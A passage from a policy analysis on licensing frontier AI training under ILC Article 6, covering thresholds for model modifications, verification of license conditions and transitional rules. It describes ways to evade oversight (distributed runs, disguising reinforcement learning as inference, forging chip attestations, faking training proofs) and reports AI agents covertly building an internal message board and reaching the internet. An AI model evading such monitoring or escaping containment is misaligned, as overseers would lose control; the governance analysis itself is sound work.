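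An outsider who carried out the long reinforcement learning run would easily pass this threshold. Since the original model is above 10²⁵ FLOP, the outsider would have to notify the European Commission and take on the duties for models with systemic risk, including evaluations and incident reports. An outsider who made either of the small fine-tunes would use only about 1/6,700 of the threshold compute.

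If the outsider doesn't know how much compute went into a systemic-risk model and can't estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a sixth of the threshold that would apply if the developer in the standing example disclosed its figure. The European Commission's text on modifiers is unclear on whether several smaller changes add up. Three companies could each use 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the model in turn, nearly doubling its total compute, without any of them clearly becoming a provider.

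The European Commission, however, treats everything the original developer does to a model after the start of its large pre-training run as part of the same model's life cycle. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) concludes that the one-third threshold therefore never applies to the original developer. A reinforcement learning run that would make an outsider a provider does not create a new model when the original developer does it.

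This is sensible because the original developer already has the full set of duties, including continuous risk assessment and more thorough checks before key decisions, while an outsider may have none until it becomes a provider. But the question under Article 6(1)(b) is whether the authority needs to review the activity again, and the answer doesn't depend on who carries out the reinforcement learning.

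A developer that builds a new model from old weights could also benefit if later versions count as the same model. It might add 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training and claim to be continuing the same life cycle. The European Commission would probably reply that training on this scale is a new large pre-training run, but its guidelines set no firm boundary between continued training and a new run. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) argues that the guidelines never clearly define an AI model, which leaves doubt about who has modified one and whether some modified versions escape regulation.

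Under the European Commission's guidelines, the one-third figure is an indicator of a broader test. An outsider who modifies a model becomes a provider if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could therefore treat the dangerous fine-tune as significant even if it falls below one-third. However, its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed one-third of the original compute. Neither document is binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

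The European Commission justifies the threshold by arguing that a modification this large can be expected to change the model significantly. Even if that is true, smaller modifications could also change the risk. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold, which it set high to spare most businesses that adapt models. Businesses that exceed it only have to document their own changes and training data, unless the model poses systemic risk.

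Another part of the guidelines is closer to Article 6. A developer can try to persuade the European Commission that a model above 10²⁵ FLOP does not pose systemic risk. If it succeeds, it must notify the Commission again when it learns that the facts behind that decision will change substantially. This duty depends on how the planned change compares with what officials assessed, and a small fine-tune could trigger it.

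The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software used in hiring, also don't use a compute threshold. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that if a system is already in service when those rules take effect, they cover its private operator only if the design later changes significantly. That test can capture a small but important change, though it leaves operators less certain about when it applies.

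### California and the draft treaty

California counts later fine-tuning and other modifications toward its threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. The long reinforcement learning run would therefore push our example model past the threshold after about 58 days, two-thirds of the way through the run.

This improves on an earlier American rule. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in 2025, also set its threshold at 10²⁶. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out that the order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. A developer could have argued that two runs of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP were separate and that neither reached the threshold.

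California law requires the developer of a model above its threshold to publish a report when deploying a "substantially modified version" of that model (quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The phrase doesn't specify an amount of compute, so it could cover a small fine-tune that removes the model's safeguards. However, the developer only has to publish the report and doesn't need anyone's approval.

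It is also unclear who has to report. *More on SB 53* asks whether the duty still applies if an unaffiliated third party modifies the model. If it does, the original developer could have to report on versions it has never seen, or someone who spent $4,200 on a fine-tune might have to publish the same kind of report as a frontier developer.

The small fine-tunes in the standing example don't raise this question, because they bring the total to only about 6.0003 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well below the threshold. The legislature knew that compute would not identify every dangerous model. It acknowledged in its findings that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that this may require further legislation (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025). The state's technology department must review the law's definitions every year, according to the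 National Law Review.

The draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It* has a separate post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP. The long reinforcement learning run is 600 times larger, so the treaty would ban it. But Article IV allows any run below 10²² FLOP without oversight or approval, which covers both small fine-tunes. Under that article, somebody could fine-tune the model in the standing example on more than three billion tokens of dangerous material before having to report it.

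The treaty's limit is a fixed amount of compute, while the European Commission's rises with the size of the original model. The Commission prefers a relative threshold because each token of fine-tuning takes more compute on a larger model, and it doesn't want to penalize people who modify small ones. A fixed limit allows less fine-tuning on larger models. A model with 50 billion active parameters could be fine-tuned on about 330 billion tokens before reaching 10²³ FLOP, but the model in the standing example could be fine-tuned on only 33 billion. If larger models are generally more dangerous, that is an advantage of the fixed limit.

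| Change | Compute added | Article 6 | European Commission | California | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger successor | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | (b) under a program license | New model, new notice | Report at release | Banned |
| Long reinforcement learning run | 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | (b) | Same model for the original developer, new provider if an outsider does it | Takes the model past the threshold | Banned |
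| Fine-tune for insurance | 3 × 10²¹ FLOP | Neither, if safeguards hold | Below one-third | Total stays below the threshold | No approval needed |
| Fine-tune that makes the model dangerous | 3 × 10²¹ FLOP | (b), or (c) if the model was outside the articles | Below one-third, though the broader test might apply | Total stays below the threshold | No approval needed |
| New tools or longer reasoning | None in training | (b) or (c) if the risk may rise enough | No new model, but the developer's risk assessment continues | Not counted as training | Not counted as training |
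| Dangerous fine-tune of published weights abroad | 3 × 10²¹ FLOP | Usually (a) or (c), in the modifier's country | Below one-third, though the broader test might apply | Total stays below the threshold | No approval needed |

The two small fine-tunes get almost the same treatment under all three sets of rules, although one is routine and the other may be very dangerous. A state that used only a compute test to identify major changes would misapply Article 6(1)(b).

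### Testing what the model can do

The authority could instead compare the modified model with the version it approved. The change would be major if the new version were noticeably better at dangerous tasks, refused fewer dangerous requests, or were more likely to get around its controls. This test matches the wording of Article 6 much better than a count of operations does.

Evaluating every new version is also more expensive. Suppose a thorough evaluation costs $50,000. That is a tiny fraction of the cost of the $84 million pre-training run, but 12 times the cost of the insurance fine-tune. A developer that made a new version every week would spend $2.6 million a year on evaluations, and a small company might stop adapting models.

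As Williams and colleagues explain, companies that modify someone else's model may also lack the access or information they need to identify the risks. The original developer knows more about the model but can't predict every modification others will make. If a rule required every modifier to carry out a full evaluation, these outside companies would find it hardest to comply.

Capability tests also come too late for some changes. The developer can test a small fine-tune before anyone uses it, but the danger in a long reinforcement learning run may arise during the run. The authority has to decide on such a run based on its training plan, sandbox and size. Compute is more useful here, because a very large run is unlikely to be a routine adjustment.

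### Approving routine changes in advance

A developer could avoid applying for each small change by getting a range of changes approved along with its license. In the draft treaty, the closest example in AI, the international agency would approve a set of small modifications to the training procedure before a run starts. The developer's country would then report each modification when the developer made it. American regulators already use predetermined change control plans for medical devices in much the same way.

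A plan for the standing example might have these terms:

1. The developer may fine-tune each new version on up to 10 billion tokens, which takes 3 × 10²² FLOP. All versions together may use no more than 10²⁴ FLOP a year.
2. The training data may concern only the trades listed in the plan. It may not include material on dangerous pathogens, weapons or methods of attacking computers.
3. Nobody may use a new version outside the test environment until it has passed the agreed tests. It must refuse at least 98.5 percent of dangerous test requests and do no better on dangerous tasks than the approved version, allowing for measurement error.
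4. The developer must compare each version with the one that the authority last assessed, so that small losses don't accumulate.
5. The plan does not cover new tools, new network access or any reinforcement learning.
6. If a version fails, the developer must delete it or apply for permission to use it.

The insurance version would fit within the plan, and the developer could release it as soon as it passed the tests. The dangerous fine-tune would violate the second condition before training began. If the developer accidentally weakened the safeguards, the model should fail the third condition.

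The number of test requests considerably affects how often the test gives the wrong result. Suppose the approved model refuses 99 percent of dangerous requests. With 1,000 test requests, about one in 20 new versions with the same true refusal rate would fail by chance. If the true rate had fallen to 98 percent, about 15 percent of versions would still pass. With 10,000 requests, both errors would be very rare. Running the larger test takes little computing power, though someone has to write the requests and check that the grading is reliable.

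The plan takes more work at the start, because the developer has to describe its future changes and the authority has to assess them together. After that, routine changes require only the agreed tests. If the state includes the plan in the file it sends to other states under Article 8, it does not have to wait again for each version.

Developers would still have to apply for changes outside the plan. The authority could presume that a change is major if it uses more than 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the 10²⁵ FLOP license threshold suggested earlier. Regardless of compute, it could also presume this for new kinds of reinforcement learning, weaker safeguards, or access to outside systems that it has not assessed. The developer could try to rebut the presumption with test results, but only before making the change.

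A plan of this kind covers only license holders, so it would not stop others from modifying published weights. Williams and colleagues warn that regulating everyone who adapts models could be impractical and discourage innovation. They expect governments will need to make original developers reduce the risks from later modifications, and to place targeted duties on modifiers who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

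For published weights, the most useful duty would probably be to have experts try to make the model dangerous before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If the experts succeeded, the authority could refuse permission to publish. This test would be a heavy burden for a small developer, but it would fall on one organization instead of thousands, and it would happen while the developer could still keep the weights private.

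## How could a state check that license conditions are kept?

The conditions in the specimen license protect people abroad only if the authority can tell when the developer breaks them. Article 5 requires suitable monitoring mechanisms but leaves their design to each state. AI training is harder to monitor than a smelter because it gives off no fumes to measure, and a permitted run and a forbidden one can use the same chips in the same building.

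### What is visible from outside

How easily a state can spot a training run depends on how many chips the run needs. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second performs about 3.46 × 10¹⁹ in a day. To perform C operations in d days, a developer therefore needs n chips:

n = C / (3.46 × 10¹⁹ × d)

In the running example, pre-training takes 87 days on 20,000 chips, or 35 days on about 50,000. The one-billion-token fine-tune needs only about 87 chips for one day.

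If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, 50,000 chips need 70 megawatts and 20,000 need 28 megawatts. Satellites can photograph the cooling equipment at sites of either size, and the electricity company, the planning office and the chip seller all know about them. The 87 chips need about 120 kilowatts and fit in 11 servers, which would not be noticeable from outside the building. They would make up less than half a percent of the cluster in the developer's own data center.

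A state can therefore find the sites capable of frontier pre-training without the developer's help, but it has almost no chance of finding a small, dangerous fine-tune. It also can't tell from outside what a large cluster is doing. Over the 12 months of the specimen license, the 20,000 chips could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly three times the license's ceiling, so the authority needs evidence from inside the site to know whether the developer has kept to it.

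### The evidence for each condition

| Condition | Evidence that the developer is keeping it | What the evidence could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compute ceiling | An account of every chip-hour at the site, checked against electricity records | Training at another site |
| Permitted data and environments | Records of the data and code, fixed before the run, and repeats of sampled stretches of training | A small amount of added data |
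| Containment | Records from the network equipment, and attempts by outside testers to break out | A route that nobody thought to test |
| Weight security | Records of who opened the files and how much data left the site, and attempted thefts by hired testers | An employee with a hard drive |
| Hold points | Proof that the weights did not change until the authority consented | Work on an undeclared copy |
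| Incident reports | The raw monitoring records, compared with the reports | Incidents that the monitoring did not record |

A state could check the compute ceiling mostly by accounting for chip-hours. The cluster has about 175 million chip-hours a year, and the licensed training should use at most 56 million of them. The developer would have to explain the other 119 million, for example by showing that it used them to serve customers. Chip-hours are an imperfect measure of compute because some software uses chips more efficiently. If each chip had a theoretical peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, 56 million chip-hours could yield up to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. So officials would also need to see the model's size and the number of tokens it trained on.

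Containment is harder to prove because the developer has to show that something did not happen. Records of outside connections would not have revealed the message board that OpenAI's agents set up in May 2026, because it was on an internal server that the agents had permission to use. Inspectors would have to examine traffic within the research network as well as traffic leaving it.

Incident reports depend on the definition of an incident. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) summarizes voluntary practices for training and testing AI agents that three American agencies published on October 16, 2026. The practices define a control incident as significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise human oversight or the operator's limits on its task, and a near-miss as an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An inspector who can see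 the near-misses is more likely to notice a bad run before it hurts anyone.

The agencies exclude actions that an attacker tricked the agent into taking, because they count those as instructed. The specimen license is broader and covers any unauthorized contact with an outside system, whatever the cause.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report covered incidents to the Homeland Security Department within 15 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). But it has a larger gap, because it covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face intrusion began in a test of an unreleased model, so it might not have counted, although the sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion. In California, the plan that Governor Gavin Newsom presented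 on November 18 would extend the state's disclosure rules to losses of control like that one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026).

### Signed records of training

Developers already record the loss, the settings and the order of the data during a run, because engineers use these records to find faults. To turn the records into evidence, a developer can compute a short string of characters from each file, called a hash, that changes if anybody alters the file. It can then sign the hashes and send them to the authority every hour, with each entry including the hash of the previous one. If the developer later rewrites a file, the new version won't match the hash that the authority holds.

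Software companies use hashes and signatures every day, so the method is mature. It also protects trade secrets well, because nobody can reconstruct a checkpoint or a dataset from its hash. But it shows only that the developer has not changed the record since sending it. The record could have been false from the start, or the developer could have left a run out of it.

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to detect unlogged training runs. Software built into each AI chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights in the chip's memory. Inspectors would read the fingerprints on a sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a training record that accounted for them. Governments would also track chip sales to stop anyone from gathering a large number of unmonitored chips.

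If a hidden run uses a fraction f of the chips, and inspectors check n chips at random, their chance of finding at least one that took part is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Shavit's scheme suits the large training runs it was meant for but is much less practical against small ones. Inspectors would need to check 59 chips to have a 95 percent chance of catching a hidden run on 1,000 of the 20,000 chips. For the same chance of catching a fine-tune on 87 chips, they would need to check almost 700, and even then they would find nothing unless the chips had saved a fingerprint on the day of the fine-tune.

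### Repeating part of the training

Inspectors can test whether a logged run happened by repeating some of it. They take a checkpoint, train it on the data the log lists for the next hour, and compare the result with the next checkpoint.

The two versions will not match exactly, because chips add long lists of numbers in slightly different orders, which changes the rounding errors. Inspectors therefore have to accept small differences, and a cheat can exploit that tolerance. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia et al., 2021) described an early version of the method, and *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang et al., 2022) showed how to fake its evidence. No regulator has yet tested the method at large scale, so officials should treat a match as good evidence but not as proof.

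Inspectors could check a developer's record of a training run by repeating samples of the run, which costs little compared with the whole run. The pre-training in the standing example lasts about 2,100 hours, and repeating one hour takes 20,000 chip-hours, or $40,000 at $2 per chip-hour. If the developer had falsified the record for a tenth of the hours, inspectors would need to repeat 29 randomly chosen hours for a 95 percent chance of including at least one with a false record. That would cost about $1.2 million, or 1.4 percent of the cost of the run.

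The same sample would probably miss a billion tokens of forbidden data, because all of it could fit into a single hour of the record. Inspectors who repeated 29 hours would have a 1.4 percent chance of picking that hour. Tests of the finished model for dangerous abilities would be more likely to reveal the forbidden data.

This method also exposes the most trade secrets, since inspectors need the weights, the data and the code. The developer could reduce this risk by having the inspectors work in a sealed room on its premises, on computers that both sides had examined, and letting only the result leave the room.

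Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat. The model's output is partly random, and a tool may return a different answer the next day. The developer would have to log every attempt, tool response and score. Inspectors could then check whether a given checkpoint was likely to have produced the logged attempts, and whether training on those attempts led to the next checkpoint.

### Reports from data centers and cloud providers

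When a developer rents chips from a cloud provider, the provider knows how many it uses and for how long. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) proposed using cloud providers as record keepers and verifiers. A provider would identify its large customers and report those whose use suggested a training run above the threshold. Providers already measure use for billing, so a state could introduce basic reports quickly.

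The provider can count chip-hours without reading the customer's data, so these reports don't expose the content of the training. They do reveal how much the customer is training and when, which is sensitive if the provider also makes AI models. Data center staff should therefore send the reports to the authority without passing them through the provider's AI researchers.

A landlord's report is most useful if the landlord has no stake in the training run. Some developers own their data centers and would be reporting on themselves. In those cases, the authority could use the electricity company's meter readings as a rough independent check, which would show, for example, if a cluster that the developer recorded as idle had drawn 28 megawatts for four months.

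### Chips that attest to their use

Some recent AI chips can already sign a statement of their identity and the software they started with, using a secret key that the manufacturer puts in each chip. Cloud customers use these statements to check that the provider cannot read their data. A regulator could use them to check that a server was running an approved program that counted operations or recorded the weights.

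Signed statements reveal little about the model, which helps protect trade secrets. But they give a regulator less assurance than a cloud customer, because the customer mainly worries about outsiders and dishonest software, while the regulator has to worry about the company that owns the server. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on several manufacturers' secure hardware that used equipment costing less than $1,000. With physical access to a server, they could extract secret keys and forge the server's signed statements. A developer has physical access to its own servers, so the authority would also need seals, cameras or surprise visits.

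*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and methods that depend on people, such as whistleblower programs. Anyone trying to cheat would have to defeat several layers at once. But many of the technologies had not yet been built or tested against serious attack. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) still lists verification among the technologies whose development the United States should speed up. A license granted in 2026 should therefore not depend on chips to monitor their owners' compliance.

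### Split runs and disguised runs

A developer could avoid a single conspicuous cluster by spreading a training run over several sites. Ordinary pre-training requires very fast connections because the chips constantly exchange updates. *DiLoCo* (Douillard et al., Google DeepMind, 2023) describes a method in which groups of chips train separately and combine their results only occasionally. In the paper's experiments, this cut communication by a factor of 500 with no loss of performance. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect used a related method to train the model INTELLECT-1 on three continents. That training run used about one-thousandth of the compute in the standing example.

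If the developer in the standing example used ten sites of 2,000 chips, each would need about 2.8 megawatts and attract much less attention. The sites would still have to exchange updates roughly as large as the model itself. A one-terabyte update takes 13 minutes to send at 10 gigabits per second, but would take days under the specimen license's limit on outgoing data. The limit is meant to prevent theft, but it also makes it hard for the licensed site to contribute to a hidden, distributed run. Compression would weaken this protection, and the limit does not apply to sites the authority doesn't know about. Chip sales records and joint reports from cloud providers would be better ways to find such sites.

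Signed records work fairly well for a training run that the developer splits over time, if the record for each part must include the hash of the weights it started from. The authority can then follow the hashes back through the earlier parts and add up the compute.

Reinforcement learning poses a different difficulty because much of it looks like ordinary use. The model generates attempts the same way it generates answers for customers, and the software adjusts the weights only afterward. Generating a token takes about a third as many operations as training on it, but generation tends to use chips less efficiently. If generation were one-fifth as efficient as training, it would take more than 60 percent of the chip time. A cloud provider looking only at electricity and network traffic could easily mistake such a run for a popular product.

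A state could check whether a model on customer servers is being trained by looking at its weights, which change during training and stay the same while the model serves customers. If the hash of the weights has not changed since last month, nobody has trained that copy. The check has to include any small add-on files, since developers often fine-tune a model by training a few extra weights and leaving the originals unchanged. It would miss a developer that collected its customers' conversations and trained on them later at another site, but officials could look for that by asking what happens to the stored conversations.

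### Evaluators inside the company

Someone who works inside an AI company can ask about things that logs don't record. The idea of placing outside evaluators there became prominent in September 2026, when Dario Amodei pledged to do so at Anthropic, with access like that of employees, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI.

Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a consulting firm. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly and has run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet.

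METR's arrangement with Anthropic is more convincing. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space, and tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic gave up its right to block METR's publications. It can ask METR to remove only customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture details and a few similar categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

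OpenAI signed agreements on November 16 with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The four evaluators receive checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring records as each assessment requires. Apollo's team of six will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developers. Among other things, it will check whether training rewarded such behavior and whether models have attempted it during internal use. Goodfire will study models' internals to help monitor training runs. thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but judges that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

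One term, particularly awkward for an inspector, bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that it declined. This protects OpenAI from rumors, but it also gives the company influence over how Apollo can use some of the most revealing evidence.

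Good access doesn't guarantee that the public learns the result. METR investigated how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic, and published its report with parts removed. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow the acceleration, and that METR said the redactions included some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. Readers have to take those conclusions partly on trust. A licensing authority should be able to read the full version, even if it keeps the details secret.

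The White House accord lets each company choose its auditor. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* presents this as an advantage because the auditor needs no government license. It also suggests that the Federal Trade Commission might punish companies that break their public promises. But a company that chooses its own auditor can avoid one known for being difficult. Newsom's plan tries to address this by checking whether auditors assess risks accurately.

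Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that on November 30 Amodei proposed requiring embedded evaluators, as well as risk assessments before training and internal deployment. Anthropic's earlier draft bill would require outside evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and to report within 72 hours any imminent risk of the kinds the bill lists, according to Baker Botts. For Article 5, this duty to report would matter more than the evaluators' presence inside the company, because an evaluator who sees a broken condition but may discuss it only with the developer is not part of the state's monitoring.

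In a paper on auditing frontier AI, Brundage et al. (2026) start from the problem that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge companies' claims about safety and security. The paper grades audits by how much assurance they provide, from limited reviews at one point in time to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. Embedded evaluators in 2026 fall somewhere between the two. They see far more than an outside tester but largely depend on the company to show them the right servers.

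### Whistleblowers

An employee may be the only realistic source of evidence about a very small training run. Even for a six-minute fine-tune, somebody has to collect the data, write the instructions and test the result. If any of these people can safely report a violation to the authority, the developer takes a considerable risk by breaking the license.

California's SB 53 already protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, and Anthropic's draft bill would protect whistleblowers too. A hotline for such reports costs little. An employee may reveal trade secrets through it, but only to officials who must keep them confidential, which harms the company less than a leak to the press.

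Employees may still be afraid to talk to the licensing authority. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Balesni as writing that former colleagues were "afraid to speak". Whoever is right about the dismissals, employees who have to guess which conversations are permitted will probably say less. A license could remove that doubt by stating that no confidentiality rule applies to conversations with the authority.

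Whistleblowing also becomes less reliable as AI agents take over more of the work. If an agent collects the data, writes the code and starts the run, there may be no employee who knows enough to report a breach.

### Two proposals from November 2026

The unsigned American proposal *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would replace the evaluators with government employees. A team of federal examiners would work inside each company that develops the most advanced models and review its safeguards during development. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models but could review only national security matters, not content moderation or business decisions. The proposal compares them to examiners at large banks and Pentagon staff stationed in contractors' factories.

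The examiners would measure each model against a scale of hazard levels that several agencies would publish within six months. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each level would have required safeguards, much as laboratories need stronger protections for more dangerous germs. Companies that knowingly concealed serious risks could face civil liability.

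Unlike the pledges, this proposal settles who pays the evaluators and whom they answer to. It would also give the state much of the monitoring that Article 5 calls for. It would not satisfy Article 6 by itself, because it provides for checks on safeguards but does not require a company to wait for permission before training. It also does not explain how the examiners would know that they had seen every training run. They would need signed records and an accounting of chip-hours, because a developer could otherwise show them one well-run project and conceal other work.

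Craig Martin and Michael Kelly argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Just Security, 2026) that the development and deployment of frontier AI can be constrained in ways that people can verify, report and independently audit. This is plausible for conditions that leave a definite trace, such as a hold point, where the hash of the weights shows whether they changed before the authority gave its consent. The argument is harder to sustain for a ban on certain training data, because a small amount of that data is enough to break the ban and neither an auditor nor a repeated sample is likely to find it.

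### Monitoring terms for the specimen license

An authority that had to rely on methods available in 2026 could add these terms to the specimen license:

1. Every hour, the developer must send the authority signed hashes of its latest checkpoint and of the data and environments used since the previous one.
2. Every month, it must account for all chip-hours at the site. The electricity supplier must confirm the site's consumption directly to the authority.
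3. Two inspectors employed by the authority may work at the site, read the records of the network equipment without asking the developer for copies, and speak to any employee in private.
4. After pre-training, the authority may choose any 30 hours of the run and have inspectors repeat them at the site at the developer's expense.
5. Staff may use the model internally only on servers where the inspectors can confirm that the weights, including any add-on files, match the version the authority approved.

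The fourth term would cost the developer about $1.2 million. The others would mostly require staff time. The state would pay for its own inspectors, in line with the International Law Commission's division of costs.

The fifth term gives the authority some control over small fine-tunes. It can't stop an employee from making a dangerous version in six minutes, but it makes that version hard to use on the licensed site without an inspector noticing. It doesn't help once a copy has left the site, because someone could then fine-tune it in a day on 87 rented chips, which none of these terms covers. For the smallest runs, the authority has to depend on the developer to keep the weights on the licensed site.

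## What happens to training already under way, and when must it stop?

When a licensing law takes effect, some developers will be in the middle of unauthorized training runs. Article 6(2) covers those runs, and Article 6(3) covers developers who get a license and then break its terms. In either case, the state may have to stop the training and deal with a partly finished model.

### Existing activities and old permits

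Article 6(2) extends the authorization requirement to "all pre-existing activities" covered by the articles, so a state can't exempt a developer merely because training had already begun. The International Law Commission's commentary to the final text, in *International liability for injurious consequences* (2001), accepts that applying the requirement immediately might be unreasonable and that operators may need "a suitable period of time" to comply. The state decides whether the activity stops or continues while the operator applies for authorization. The Commission assumes that the state will stop the activity if it refuses authorization.

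The Commission did not suggest how long the grace period should be. One year is a small part of a chemical plant's life, but even three months would exempt the entire 87-day training run in the standing example.

The state must also review permits it has already issued for existing activities. Few countries have permits for AI training, but a state that had licensed computing clusters would have to check whether it had considered harm abroad when it granted the licenses. The Commission notes that states generally make adjustments to existing permits whenever they introduce new terms because of safety standards or new international obligations. So if a state tightened its standard for sandboxes, it would be normal for it to reopen licenses granted under the old one.

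Operators may object to new demands. One comment in the International Law Commission's 1993 debate was that such demands could look like a departure from the state's original undertakings, or a change to an investment contract. A company that built a data center relying on a promise of stable rules might claim compensation. A state can reduce this risk by reserving the right in every license to change its conditions.

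### Who bore the risk in earlier drafts

Barboza's 1993 draft had a separate article on existing activities. A state that discovered an unauthorized hazardous activity had to warn the operator that it needed to get permission. The activity could continue in the meantime, but the state would be liable for any harm the activity caused. One view in the debate was that a warning was too weak and the state should order the operator to comply. A few members preferred to leave the question of the state's responsibility open.

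In 1994 the International Law Commission strengthened the state's duty toward the operator by requiring the state to "direct" the operator to get permission. It also softened the state's liability by saying that the state could let the activity continue "at its own risk". The Commission explained that without some hint of consequences, the state would have no incentive to act quickly. Some members wanted to delete "at its own risk" because it prejudged a question of liability that the Commission had not yet discussed. Others replied that the phrase only kept the possibility of liability open, and that deleting it would upset the balance between the state of origin and the states at risk. The International Law Commission's *Report of the Working Group on International Liability* (1996) kept the wording.

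By 1998 the International Law Commission had separated prevention from liability. It replaced the article with a single sentence applying the authorization requirement to existing activities, and dropped the phrase "at its own risk". It added the duty to review old permits in 2001.

The final text therefore requires more of the state's administration, but delay in itself is no longer risky for the state. An authority could let an AI training run finish simply by taking the normal time to consider the application. Due diligence still applies during that time, so the state could not ignore signs that the run was dangerous.

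### Four developers on the first day

Suppose the law takes effect when the developer in the standing example is halfway through pre-training. The developer has used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and has about 43 days left. The authority needs 226 days to decide on an application if it waits the full period for other countries' replies. If it lets the run continue, pre-training will finish about six months before the decision. If it stops the run and the chips stay idle, the wait will cost about $217 million, more than two and a half times the cost of the whole run.

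A sensible compromise would be to let pre-training continue under interim conditions but forbid reinforcement learning, the stage in which OpenAI's agents reached the internet, until the authority has decided. Inspectors could check the security of the weights within days. The commentary to Article 6(2) allows this compromise because it lets the state choose whether work continues while an application is pending.

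The wait under Article 8 makes the compromise slightly awkward, because a notified country could object that interim permission amounts to authorization. The licensing state could answer this objection better if its conditions were strict and it remained free in practice to refuse the license.

A second developer has already released its model but keeps training it, with a new round of reinforcement learning every few weeks. Article 6(2) fits this case best, because the training has no natural end for the state to wait for. Stopping would also cause fairly little disruption, since customers can keep using the latest version. The state could let the developer finish the current round and require permission before the next.

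A third developer has finished training, and its staff use the model internally. The state can't give prior permission for a run that is over. If the state licenses the whole program, as in the specimen license, internal use is part of the licensed activity, so the developer must apply. If it licenses only training, the developer needs permission only if internal use is itself a covered activity. After the incidents of 2026, an authority could reasonably conclude that it is. The authority could assess the model more easily than before training, because officials could test it.

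The fourth developer has finished training its model and released it, so here too there is no training to authorize. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the state can regulate the service or have it switched off, as happened to Anthropic's models in June. If the weights have been published, the developer has nothing left to stop. Anyone who later fine-tunes them into something dangerous needs permission for that new work.

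A law announced in advance also gives developers a reason to start large runs early. The legislature could discourage this by denying interim permission to any run that began after it published the bill.

### How the European Union treated older models

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025, but developers of models already on the European market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply. This grace period depends on when the developer released the model, whereas Article 6(2) of the ILC articles depends on whether the activity is still going on.

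| Situation on the first day | Training left to authorize under Article 6 | Treatment under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training half finished | The rest of the run and any post-training | No grace period if the release came later |
| Released model in continual post-training | Each further round | Two years, probably including later versions |
| Finished model in internal use | None | Mostly outside the Act until it reaches the market |
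| Finished and released model | None | Two years |

A developer partway through a training run on August 2, 2025 had to meet the new duties when it released the model, even if it had done most of the work before those duties existed. This is stricter than treating the run as an old activity, but the developer did not have to stop training or ask for permission.

The second row of the table shows the main weakness of the European approach. Under the European Commission's guidelines, later training by the original developer doesn't create a new model. A developer could therefore argue that a model released in July 2025 kept its grace period through two years of further training, even if that training made it much more dangerous. Under Article 6, each further round would need permission, and a new kind of reinforcement learning could also count as a major change.

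Many of the AI models on the market in 2025 will also be obsolete before their developers have to comply in 2027. That may not matter much if the models are weak by 2027 standards. The European Commission's guidelines also excuse developers from retraining old models where this would be impossible or disproportionately burdensome. An authority applying Article 6(2) could show similar restraint about past training, because a license cannot change how a developer has already collected its data, but it would have less reason to be lenient about how the developer now guards the weights.

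### When a developer breaks its license

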